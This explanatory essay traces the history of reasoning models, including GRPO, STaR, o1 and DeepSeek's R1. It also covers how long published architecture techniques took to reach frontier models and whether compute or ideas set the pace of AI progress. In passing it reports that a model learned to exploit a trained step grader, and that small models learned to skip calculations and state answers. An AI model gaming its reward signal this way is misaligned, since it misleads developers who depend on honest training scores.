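Nobody has to write or grade the steps in between. But the third step needs a baseline, because a success means more on a hard problem than on an easy one. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates the expected reward with a second network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the other solutions to the same problem instead. Each solution's advantage is

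*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils remain if seven boxes hold 12 each and nine pencils get lost. The correct answer is 75, and the model writes four solutions.

| Solution | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 84 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 93 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 19 | 0 | −0.58 |

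The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first solution gets 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. Every token in the solution gets that number, including those in any useless steps. If three of the four solutions had been right, each right one would have got +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore discards such groups.

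GRPO saves memory, but reasoning models did not depend on it. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but almost as well after they tuned one of them.

DeepSeek's most direct test of the recipe was R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The model trained for 10,400 steps, writing 16 solutions to each of 32 problems at every step, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 DeepSeek added several thousand edited examples and further rounds of training.

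### From written rationales to o1

In May 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind published about 100,000 algebra questions with written explanations of the answers. They trained an LSTM to produce the explanation before choosing among five options. It got 36% right, while a standard attention network got 21%, hardly better than guessing.

Two harder collections followed in 2021. MATH, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 competition problems, and the best model they tried solved 6.9%. GSM8K, from Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, has 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps. Cobbe's group also trained a verifier, a network that estimates whether a solution is right. A version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier chose one. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. To train the verifier, the group sampled many solutions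 and checked their final answers automatically. This is the first half of the later recipe, but the group used the results to train the verifier, not to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

That November, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" while adding long numbers or tracing a program. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large enough model could do something similar without extra training. Their method, chain-of-thought prompting, puts a few worked examples in the prompt. In the final version of their paper, it raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters gained little.

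In March 2022, STaR trained a model on its own reasoning. Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model with 6 billion parameters write solutions, kept those with correct answers, trained the model on them and repeated the process. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. It reached 10.7% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 5.8% for the same model trained to answer directly. In November, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried related methods on a model with 70 billion parameters and cut the best published error on GSM8K from 16.8% to 12.7%. The approach worked in 2022, but it improved results by only a few percentage points.

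OpenAI's next major paper on the subject, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues in May 2023, concentrated on the verifier. People graded 800,000 individual solution steps, and a verifier trained on those grades chose from 1,860 solutions to each problem. Its choice was correct for 78.2% of a sample of MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained only on final answers.

DeepSeekMath returned to training the model itself in February 2024. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote 64 solutions of up to 1,024 tokens for each question. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Less than a year later, R1-Zero gained 62 points on much harder problems.

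### Stronger base models

DeepSeek's failures are the most direct evidence that earlier base models were too weak. Guo and colleagues first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they got longer. Larger models improved substantially, and a small model pretrained for maths also did so in a separate experiment.

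| Base model | AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 7 billion and 16 billion parameters | No meaningful gain |
| Qwen2-Math, 7 billion | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion (37 billion used per token) | 77.9% |

Training reasoning models had to wait for stronger base models partly because a group of sampled solutions is useful for training only if at least one is correct. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 solutions contain a correct one. At a success rate of 15.6%, where R1-Zero started on AIME, 93% do. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1-Zero, used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pretraining, ten times as much as GPT-3.

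A weak model can also learn bad reasoning from training. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training can reinforce bad steps that sometimes reach the right answer by luck. Something like this seems to have happened in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025). Before training, models with 3 billion parameters attempted the proper calculation on probability questions but rarely completed it correctly. Afterwards, they skipped the calculation and just stated an answer.

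There is no sharp threshold, though. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, which raised its GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, that pretraining took about as much compute as training the big transformer of 2017. On harder problems, the mix of pretraining text mattered more than the model's size. The best quick predictor of whether reinforcement learning would succeed was the base model's ability to solve some of the test problems in several attempts.

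Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a similar gradual relationship in chess and in a small maths model. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more text improved faster. The small gains of 2022 fit this pattern. They accurately reflected what the method did for the models of the time, but were a poor predictor of what it would do later.

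### Reasoning text and the habit of backtracking

By 2024 the web contained many worked solutions written by chatbots. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3's training text included some pages with answers from OpenAI's models, although they say they did not add such answers on purpose. R1-Zero may therefore have started with an advantage that no model had in 2022.

They tested part of this explanation with Qwen2-Math, which came out in August 2024, before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's answers. After training, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had tuned to follow instructions. So o1's answers weren't necessary, but the step-by-step solutions of earlier chatbots may have been. *Olmo 3* (2025) points out that most such research uses base models whose makers don't reveal the pretraining data, which makes the question hard to settle.

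Plenty of useful text was older. DeepSeekMath extracted 120 billion tokens of maths from Common Crawl, and most of the work was filtering, as with GPT-3's corpus. Training on this kind of text raised a small model's GSM8K score from 2.9% to about 20%. Scientific papers didn't help in its tests, though they seem an obvious source.

A narrower possibility is that base models need certain habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of equal size identical training on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Meta's Llama about 30%. From the start, Qwen more often checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working.

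The team then trained Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, but meaningless filler of the same length did not, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the improvement. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on web pages selected and rewritten to emphasize the habits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another project, OctoThinker, in which the same recipe worked on Qwen but failed on Llama until the training text changed.

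Gandhi and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write their examples, but people could have written them in 2022. Nobody knew then that backtracking mattered more than correct solutions. Researchers learned this later by watching successful training runs.

### Long outputs, hardware and problems

A model needs room for extra tokens to backtrack. The original GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens, including the question, while R1-Zero's solutions could run to 32,768 tokens and later to 65,536. When DeepSeek raised the limit, after 8,200 training steps, accuracy and solution length both jumped. OpenAI offered a version of GPT-4 that could handle 32,768 tokens in March 2023, so DeepSeekMath's limit of 1,024 tokens a year later, which left little room for a second attempt, was a choice.

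The hardware was less of an obstacle. R1-Zero's training used 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for 198 hours, at an estimated rental cost of $202,000. At the chips' full nominal speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, this would have been 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's pretraining. The real figure must be much lower because chips spend much of their time moving data when they generate text. A large company could have afforded this run on 2022 GPUs, but it would have had to write more of the software itself, since vLLM, the program DeepSeek used to generate many answers at once, was released in 2023.

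Suitable problems already existed too. DeepSeek used about 26,000 in maths, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, and took all the maths problems from competitions held before 2023. Someone had to collect the problems and write programs to check the answers, but training didn't have to wait for new problems.

### What researchers believed

The idea of applying reinforcement learning to chains of thought would have surprised few people in the field. The post *Here’s something that confuses me about o1/o3* recalls countless discussions of it in 2022 and 2023, and asks why progress was so slow. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, an interview with three o1 researchers, describes combining language models with the reinforcement learning behind the Go program AlphaGo as a "holy grail" for many labs.

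Many researchers expected the solution to be more complicated. Guo and colleagues tried two popular additions, grading each reasoning step and tree search, and gave up on both. Grading steps was difficult because it is often unclear what counts as a step or whether it is correct, and the model learned to exploit a trained grader. Tree search, which AlphaGo used to explore possible moves, was difficult because there are far more ways to continue a text than to continue a game of Go.

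DeepSeekMath had most of the recipe for reasoning models but underestimated it. The paper found that reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts. It concluded that the training had not improved "fundamental capabilities" and suggested tree search as one way forward. Several of the same researchers later worked on R1, which had a much larger base model, room for solutions at least 32 times as long, and rewards that came directly from checking answers. By then, they also knew that OpenAI had succeeded.

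Other laboratories did not know exactly how o1 worked when it was released. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, noted on release day that its reasoning was hidden from users. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that the launch led people to imagine an explicit search procedure, when o1 wrote one long chain of thought. Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, a reposted news feature, dates OpenAI's own breakthrough to 2023. If that is right, OpenAI needed months to turn the breakthrough into a product, and other laboratories spent those months without knowing that the approach worked.

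### What the base model already contains

How much reinforcement learning for reasoning had to wait for better base models depends partly on what it adds to them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. They measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, 128 attempts will include a success 92% of the time. Raising the 2% to 60% through training therefore greatly improves pass@1 but barely changes pass@128.

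Yue and colleagues found that trained models scored higher than base models when *k* was small, but lower when it reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them.

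Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted by The Decoder, objected that the models had trained only on MATH and GSM8K, which he considered too narrow to reveal the method's limits. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a solution should count only if its reasoning is also correct, and that trained models look better by this standard. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

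Two experiments from October 2026 mostly support Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from. Most of the gain came from finishing within the token limit or getting solvable problems right more often. On 144 physics problems, only the trained models succeeded, but just 3.5% of those successes held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions. However, all 20 started from models that already wrote long chains of thought, so the comparison leaves out the first and largest step.

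Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, started from an ordinary base model with 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning had raised its AIME score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. A few changes can have a large effect, because an early token can redirect everything after it, but the base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning itself.

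The training still matters in practice because users have no answer key for picking out one good solution among hundreds. Guo and colleagues report that taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. None of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters, so the experiments don't cover the largest commercial training runs. For models of that size, though, the evidence suggests that pretraining largely determines which problems a reasoning model can solve, so a strong base model is a prerequisite.

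### The two counts

The chain runs from STaR in March 2022 to o1 in September 2024, a little under 30 months.

OpenAI has not disclosed o1's base model, so the historical count depends on an assumption about which model it was. If it was GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the wait for a trained model lasted 26 months and o1 followed four months later. DeepSeek's R1, which is better documented, also followed its base model quickly, appearing less than a month after DeepSeek-V3. As with GPT-3 and Gopher, the count overstates the wait, because OpenAI had access to its model before releasing it.

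The strict count leaves out GPT-4o, because a breakthrough in 2023 could not have depended on it. It also leaves out GRPO and the human grades for individual steps. It includes GPT-4, released in March 2023, which could write long enough answers and solved about half of the MATH problems, compared with a third for GPT-3.5. That gives 12 months of waiting and 18 months after readiness. The choice of GPT-4 is a judgement. Google's Minerva, a maths model from June 2022, solved about a third of the problems, and if that was good enough, the wait was only three months.

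If researchers had worked ten times faster after the ready date, o1 could have appeared in early May 2023 by the strict count, 16 months sooner than it did. By the historical count, it would have appeared in late May 2024, about three and a half months sooner. The strict date is particularly optimistic, because ten consecutive runs as long as R1-Zero's would alone take nearly three months.

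## How long published techniques took to reach frontier models

STaR, an early form of the training behind reasoning models, was published 30 months before o1 came out. Many smaller improvements to language models also took years to get from a paper into a leading model. This interval is called a technique's adoption lag. A leading model is one that was among the largest or most capable of its time and whose makers described its design.

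| Technique | Function | Published | First leading model | Lag (months) | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each token | January 2017 | Google's 600-billion-parameter translator, June 2020 | 41 | 2025 |
| RMSNorm | Simplifies layer normalization | October 2019 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 | Late 2023 |
| Multi-query attention | Lets all attention heads share keys and values | November 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 29 | No, a later variant replaced it |
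| SwiGLU | Lets one set of values in a layer scale another | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 | Late 2023 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks word order by rotating queries and keys | February 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 14 | Late 2023 |
| FlashAttention | Calculates attention with less use of memory | May 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 | By January 2024 |
| Grouped-query attention | Lets groups of heads share keys and values | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 | 2024 |
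| Muon | Adjusts the weights in training | October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 | Still spreading in late 2025 |

The median lag is 20 months, and the range is 2 to 41 months. Barnett (2025) gives dates for 36 techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including five of these eight, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Google's PaLM appears three times because its designers made several changes at once, as the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) shows.

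RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary encoding became common only after Meta released LLaMA, which used all three. Other developers could then copy a design that worked instead of testing each part. In a survey of open models last updated in April 2026, Raschka describes grouped-query attention as the new standard and dates the rise of mixture of experts to 2025.

Many large models did not use even successful techniques. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, checked which of 26 innovations from company laboratories the ten largest documented language models used, as of June 2023. The models used Google's 14 innovations in 55 of 140 possible cases (39%), and the shares were similar for OpenAI's five innovations (38%) and Meta's three (43%). Some of the innovations were newer than some of the models, which lowers these figures. But the list left out any idea that none of the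 ten models used, so the share for all published ideas must be much lower.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 17 of the catalogued techniques, which had a median age of 28 months by Barnett's dates. The oldest, a way of dividing work inside a GPU, was almost eleven years old. The five that DeepSeek had developed had a median age of six months, compared with 39 months for the other twelve. A company already has code and test results for its own methods, which probably explains part of the difference. Barnett warns, however, that developers are more likely to cite their own work, and DeepSeek's earlier models already used some of the older techniques.

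### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the whole network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the small network that processes each word with many alternatives, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more parameters without doing more calculation per token. The layer computes

output = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*)

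where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ is its weight. The router scores all the experts, keeps the *k* highest scores, applies softmax to those and sets the other weights to zero. The program skips every expert with a weight of zero. If *k* is 2 and the two best experts score 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the program runs only those two whether the layer has eight experts or thousands.

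The idea of a mixture of experts dates from 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, put a mixture-of-experts layer between LSTM layers and built models with up to 137 billion parameters. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, a model with 4.3 billion parameters slightly beat the best earlier LSTM after the same number of passes through the text, using 6% as much computation per word and about an eighth of the GPU time.

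But the method ran inefficiently on the hardware because each expert got too few words to justify reading its weights from memory. With 4 of 4,096 experts active for each word, a batch of 8,192 words gives each expert only eight on average. Shazeer and colleagues pooled words from many GPUs to make the batches larger, but the GPUs then had to send those words over a network that was slow compared with their arithmetic. The router also tended to favour a few experts, which then improved faster and received even more words. The team added a penalty for uneven use to prevent this.

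Software was another obstacle. In *GShard* (June 2020), Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues wrote that common programming frameworks gave little help with splitting a model efficiently across many chips. They extended Google's compiler to do the splitting automatically once a programmer had marked a few places in the code. They then trained a translation transformer with 600 billion parameters in four days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Their best ordinary transformer, with 2.3 billion parameters, had needed six weeks on the same number of cores and translated less well.

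Seven months later, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, still blamed complexity, communication overhead and unstable training for the slow uptake. They simplified the router to send each token to a single expert, although the 2017 team had believed it needed at least two to learn. Training also broke down in a fast, low-precision number format, and they fixed this without slowing training by using higher precision only inside the router. With these changes, they built models with up to a trillion parameters.

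Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, worked on all three papers, so Google's researchers clearly knew about the method. Yet PaLM, which came out 15 months after the last of them, used all of its 540 billion parameters for every token. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, did the same in 2024. DeepSeek-V3 then outperformed it while using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Meta switched to mixture of experts for Llama 4 in April 2025, more than eight years after the 2017 paper. By then the hardware and software problems had workable solutions, and DeepSeek had shown that the design could compete with the best open models.

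### Why some techniques spread faster

The techniques that spread fastest took few resources to try or carried little risk. Changes to attention are a good example because several address the same memory shortage.

As a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and rereads them for each new one. A model with 80 layers, 64 attention heads per layer, and 128 numbers in each key and each value stores about 2.6 megabytes per token at two bytes per number. For 32,768 tokens, it needs 86 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. In multi-query attention, which Shazeer proposed in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), all 64 heads share one set of keys and values, which reduces the total to 1.3 gigabytes.

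Despite the saving, multi-query attention could make training unstable. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several models with it from scratch. The loss often jumped during pretraining, and the finished models failed when trained further on long texts. The team instead gave each group of heads its own keys and values, and compared the options on Google's largest T5 model. Meta had left multi-query attention out of LLaMA, which was released more than three years after the technique was published.

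| Attention in the T5 model | Time per sample (seconds) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| One shared set (multi-query) | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| Eight shared sets (grouped-query) | 0.28 | 47.1 |

"GQA: Training Generalized Multi-Query Transformer Models from Multi-Head Checkpoints" made faster versions of a finished model by averaging the keys and values of its heads and continuing training with 5% of the original compute. A company could therefore test the method on a model it already had instead of training one from scratch.

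Most design changes have to wait for the next pretraining run. Meta's first four Llama generations came out 5 to 12 months apart, so a technique published at a random time in that period would have waited about five months on average for the next release. The actual wait would be longer, because a team settles the design before training starts.

FlashAttention calculates attention in blocks, so the GPU never has to store the full table of scores, which for 32,768 tokens has over a billion entries per head. The result is mathematically the same as standard attention, so nobody had to train a large model to find out whether quality would suffer. LLaMA used part of the method nine months after publication. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) reports that by January 2024 FlashAttention was widely popular for training large language models. It also notes that rotary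 encoding was slightly slower than the original position encoding and that programmers had only recently written special GPU code for it.

RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary encoding change what the network computes, so a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one, and a failed run at full scale is expensive. Barnett points out that the paper introducing a technique often lacks a large-scale test, which later papers supply. Rotary encoding was used in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, within months of publication, but took over a year to reach a leading model.

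Muon went through this kind of testing quickly. It is a rule for adjusting weights that treats each table of weights as a whole and evens out the size of the update in different directions. Keller Jordan and others introduced it in October 2024 while competing to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. The Chinese company Moonshot AI adapted it for a model with 16 billion parameters by February 2025 and used it that July for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. Moonshot also limited attention scores in Kimi K2 to keep training stable.

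### Google and the transformer

Google's use of the transformer shows how an organisation can slow adoption even when it has the method, the staff and the chips. Around the time of the 2017 paper, Shazeer suggested to Google's executives that they replace the search index with a huge transformer. Even Łukasz Kaiser, another inventor of the transformer, thought the idea was ridiculous at the time.

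Google began putting transformers into its products in 2018, starting with Translate. It published BERT the same year and started using it in Search in 2019. OpenAI was no faster at first. Ilya Sutskever, who knew the transformer team from his time at Google, suggested soon after the transformer paper came out that Alec Radford work on the design, and GPT-1 followed in June 2018. The companies differed more in what they did next, with Google improving its existing products while OpenAI kept enlarging a general text generator.

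Jakob Uszkoreit, who had proposed the transformer, later said that Google could probably have had GPT-3 or even GPT-3.5 in 2019, or perhaps 2020. He thought people at Google had seen what transformers could do, and that the real question was why the company did not act on it. His estimate is consistent with the hardware Google had. The 2,048 cores that Lepikhin and colleagues used had a nominal speed of about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Running at 30% of that speed, those cores would have finished GPT-3's pretraining in about three months. They were TPU v3 cores, and Google had been renting out TPU v3 chips since October 2018.

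But Uszkoreit's estimate, like Schulman's similar claim about GPT-3.5, relies on hindsight. It also implies that GPT-3 could have arrived at most about a year and a half before OpenAI's paper of May 2020, so Google's caution probably delayed the field less than it delayed Google.

The people who have explained Google's delay have their own interests to defend. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said it was not clear that launching a chatbot first would have worked as well, and that Google could do more once the public had seen how such systems behaved. Aidan Gomez, who left Google and co-founded a rival company, said that Google was not modernising or adopting the technology. Both explanations are consistent with Google having little reason to risk its large search profits on an unreliable product.

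### Techniques used before publication

All of these lags come from models whose developers described them. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because too little was public about their designs, and Barnett's catalogue covers only open models. If a closed laboratory uses a technique in January, another group publishes it in June and an open model adopts it in December, the recorded lag is six months, even though a leading model had the technique five months before publication. According to unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 already used mixture of experts in March 2023, when most open developers did not.

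Meta may have started using grouped-query attention before the paper on it appeared. The paper came out two months before Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, which is very little time to choose a design, pretrain the model and then train it on human feedback. Meta's team may have already known of the method or worked it out themselves. Ainslie and colleagues note that Markus Rabe had developed it independently and put his code online.

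Some techniques also go unreported. When the loss suddenly jumps during training, engineers can restart from an earlier saved version of the model. PaLM's team described doing this, but Cottier and colleagues suspected that many others had done it without saying so, and dropped the technique from their list.

The median lag depends heavily on what counts as the same technique. Google's first T5 paper came out a week after the RMSNorm paper and described practically the same simplification. A revised T5 used a close variant of SwiGLU eight months after the paper that introduced both. Counting these two models would cut the median from 20 months to nine.

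The most recent lags in the table are the shortest, which may reflect faster adoption but is also partly a selection effect. A technique published in late 2024 can be on the list only if somebody adopted it quickly, and one that will take four years to catch on is still missing.

### Which lags held up later advances

Most of these lags made models more expensive without delaying the next major advance. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* presented GPT-3 in May 2020. Mixture of experts, RMSNorm, multi-query attention and SwiGLU had already been published, but GPT-3 used none of them, so their slow adoption did not delay it. A chatbot built on GPT-3 would not have needed them either.

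Going without a published technique also set a laboratory back only a limited amount. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found in small-scale experiments that most individual changes cut the compute needed for a given performance by less than a factor of two. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, which doubles it about every six months, so a laboratory that ignored such a technique for two years was never more than about six months behind where it could have been. The savings also overlap. The separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, multiply to 21.7 times, but the combined changes gave only 7.9 times.

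Reasoning models are a less clear case, because they write long answers and so depend more on saving memory. FlashAttention and grouped-query attention were both in leading models by July 2023, 14 months before o1. OpenAI had also offered a version of GPT-4 with a 32,768-token context before the grouped-query paper appeared. Mixture of experts may have mattered more for DeepSeek, whose R1-Zero generated huge numbers of long solutions during training. Using all 671 billion parameters for each token would have required about 18 times as much computation.

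The transformer's adoption lag did delay later advances. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it could reconstruct up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction combined. Without the transformer, a model as good as GPT-3 would not have been feasible in 2020. GPT-1 came out twelve months after the transformer paper, and its training run took only one of those months.

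## Whether computing power or ideas set the pace

Graphics cards on sale in 2011 could have trained the translation transformer of 2017, but no affordable machine of that time could have trained GPT-3. People who study the history of AI draw opposite conclusions from such cases. Some think computing power sets the pace and useful ideas appear soon after chips can run them. Others think chips were often powerful enough for years before anyone had the right idea.

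### The case for each view

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that computing power sets the pace. Looking back over 70 years of research, he found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped only for a while. The breakthroughs came from people who ran more general methods, mainly search and learning, on much larger computers. Sutton thought researchers kept missing this because they planned as if their computing power would stay fixed.

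Several of the chains fit his account. Cireşan's group set its 2010 digit-recognition record with plain backpropagation and a fast graphics card. The encoder-decoder handled only toy examples in 1997, but almost the same design handled whole sentences in 2014. Bahdanau thought attention was a nearly obvious idea that came late because GPUs came late.

But simple ideas also went undiscovered when machines could already run them, and knowing them earlier could have sped up progress on the same hardware. Karpathy reran the 1989 digit reader and removed about 60% of its errors using only later methods. Reversing the input sentences in Google's 2014 translator added four BLEU points without new hardware. Direct preference optimization appeared 44 months after the formula it rests on. A small team could have found the error in Kaplan's scaling rule long before the Chinchilla paper did.

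Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) complicates both views by arguing that an idea often succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks happened to suit GPUs, which engineers had designed for video games. Capsule networks, which Hinton's group proposed in 2017, need operations that run poorly on the same chips. The transformer also suits GPUs because it processes all the words of a training text at once. Any history of successful ideas therefore leaves out those that never got a suitable chip, and a count of FLOP alone can't show whether the available hardware suited a given idea.

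### The transformer on AlexNet's graphics cards

The GTX 580, the card AlexNet's team used, has a nominal speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Real programs run slower. Judging by AlexNet's layer sizes and the length of its training run, the team reached about 31% of nominal speed, so 30% is a reasonable assumption. Eight cards would then perform

8 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 3.8 × 10¹² FLOP per second

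Dividing a model's training compute by this speed gives the time the cards would have needed.

| Training | Compute (FLOP) | Time on eight GTX 580s |
|---|---|---|
| Base transformer, 2017 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 10 days |
| Big transformer, 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 70 days |
| All runs in the transformer paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 months |
| BERT, large, 2018 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 years |
| GPT-2, 2019 | About 10²¹ | 8 years |
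| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 2,600 years |

The total for the transformer paper is Barnett's estimate and includes the variants the team trained to test each component. The eight cards would have cost about $4,000 at launch prices.

Memory would have been tight but sufficient for the base model. Training with Adam requires storing four numbers per parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages. At 4 bytes each, these numbers would have taken up about 1 of the card's 3 gigabytes for the base transformer's 65 million parameters. The rest would have had to hold intermediate results, so the program would have had to split each batch of text into smaller pieces and add up the gradients. The cards would also have had to exchange about 260 megabytes of gradients at each training step, but this would have added little time to a step that lasted almost nine seconds.

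The larger models would not have fit on one card. The big transformer's 213 million parameters need 3.4 gigabytes before counting intermediate results, so its builders would have had to split it across cards, as AlexNet's team did. GPT-3 needs about 2.8 terabytes, or more than 900 cards to store it. Finishing its training in a year would have taken about 21,000 cards and a network that could keep them supplied with data. MIT FutureTech's estimate for a run on 2012 hardware, scaled down in proportion, puts the cost at about $38 million. A government could have paid that, but nobody had evidence that the result would be worth anything.

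A university group could therefore have trained the base transformer in 2011, six years before it appeared. But the ten days cover only one run of a finished design, and the team found that design by trial and error. In the twelve weeks of the team's final sprint, a machine with eight P100s could have completed 168 base runs. Eight GTX 580s could have completed only eight in that time, and would have needed more than four and a half years for all 168. Using smaller test models would have shortened the search, but slow chips would still have made it much harder than the final run.

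Researchers in 2011 probably wouldn't have started the search, either. "Attention Is All You Need" aimed to replace the recurrent networks in attention-based translators, which worked well but trained slowly. No such translators existed in 2011. Residual connections and layer normalization, which keep a deep transformer trainable, came in 2015 and 2016. None of these advances needed chips newer than those available in 2011, so the missing pieces were mostly ideas. But fast GPUs had helped create the interest in neural networks that led to those ideas, so compute indirectly influenced when the transformer appeared.

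### Measuring what an idea is worth

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. It lets researchers compare better methods directly with bigger computers. Adopting a method with a gain of 3 improves performance as much as tripling the hardware.

This assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead treats the gain as a function *f*(*C*), so that the old method with compute *C* performs as well as the new one with *C*/*f*(*C*). A gain of 3 for a small model may then grow to 30 for a large one or disappear.

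Gundlach and colleagues first measured individual improvements by removing them one at a time from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each sub-layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of an older unit | 1.17 |
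| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

They then undid four improvements together to recreate something like the 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains gives an expected difference of 3.55 times, but the measured difference was only 1.33 times. Removing one part from a design built around it exaggerates that part's contribution, because the other parts no longer match. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than the Model T did.

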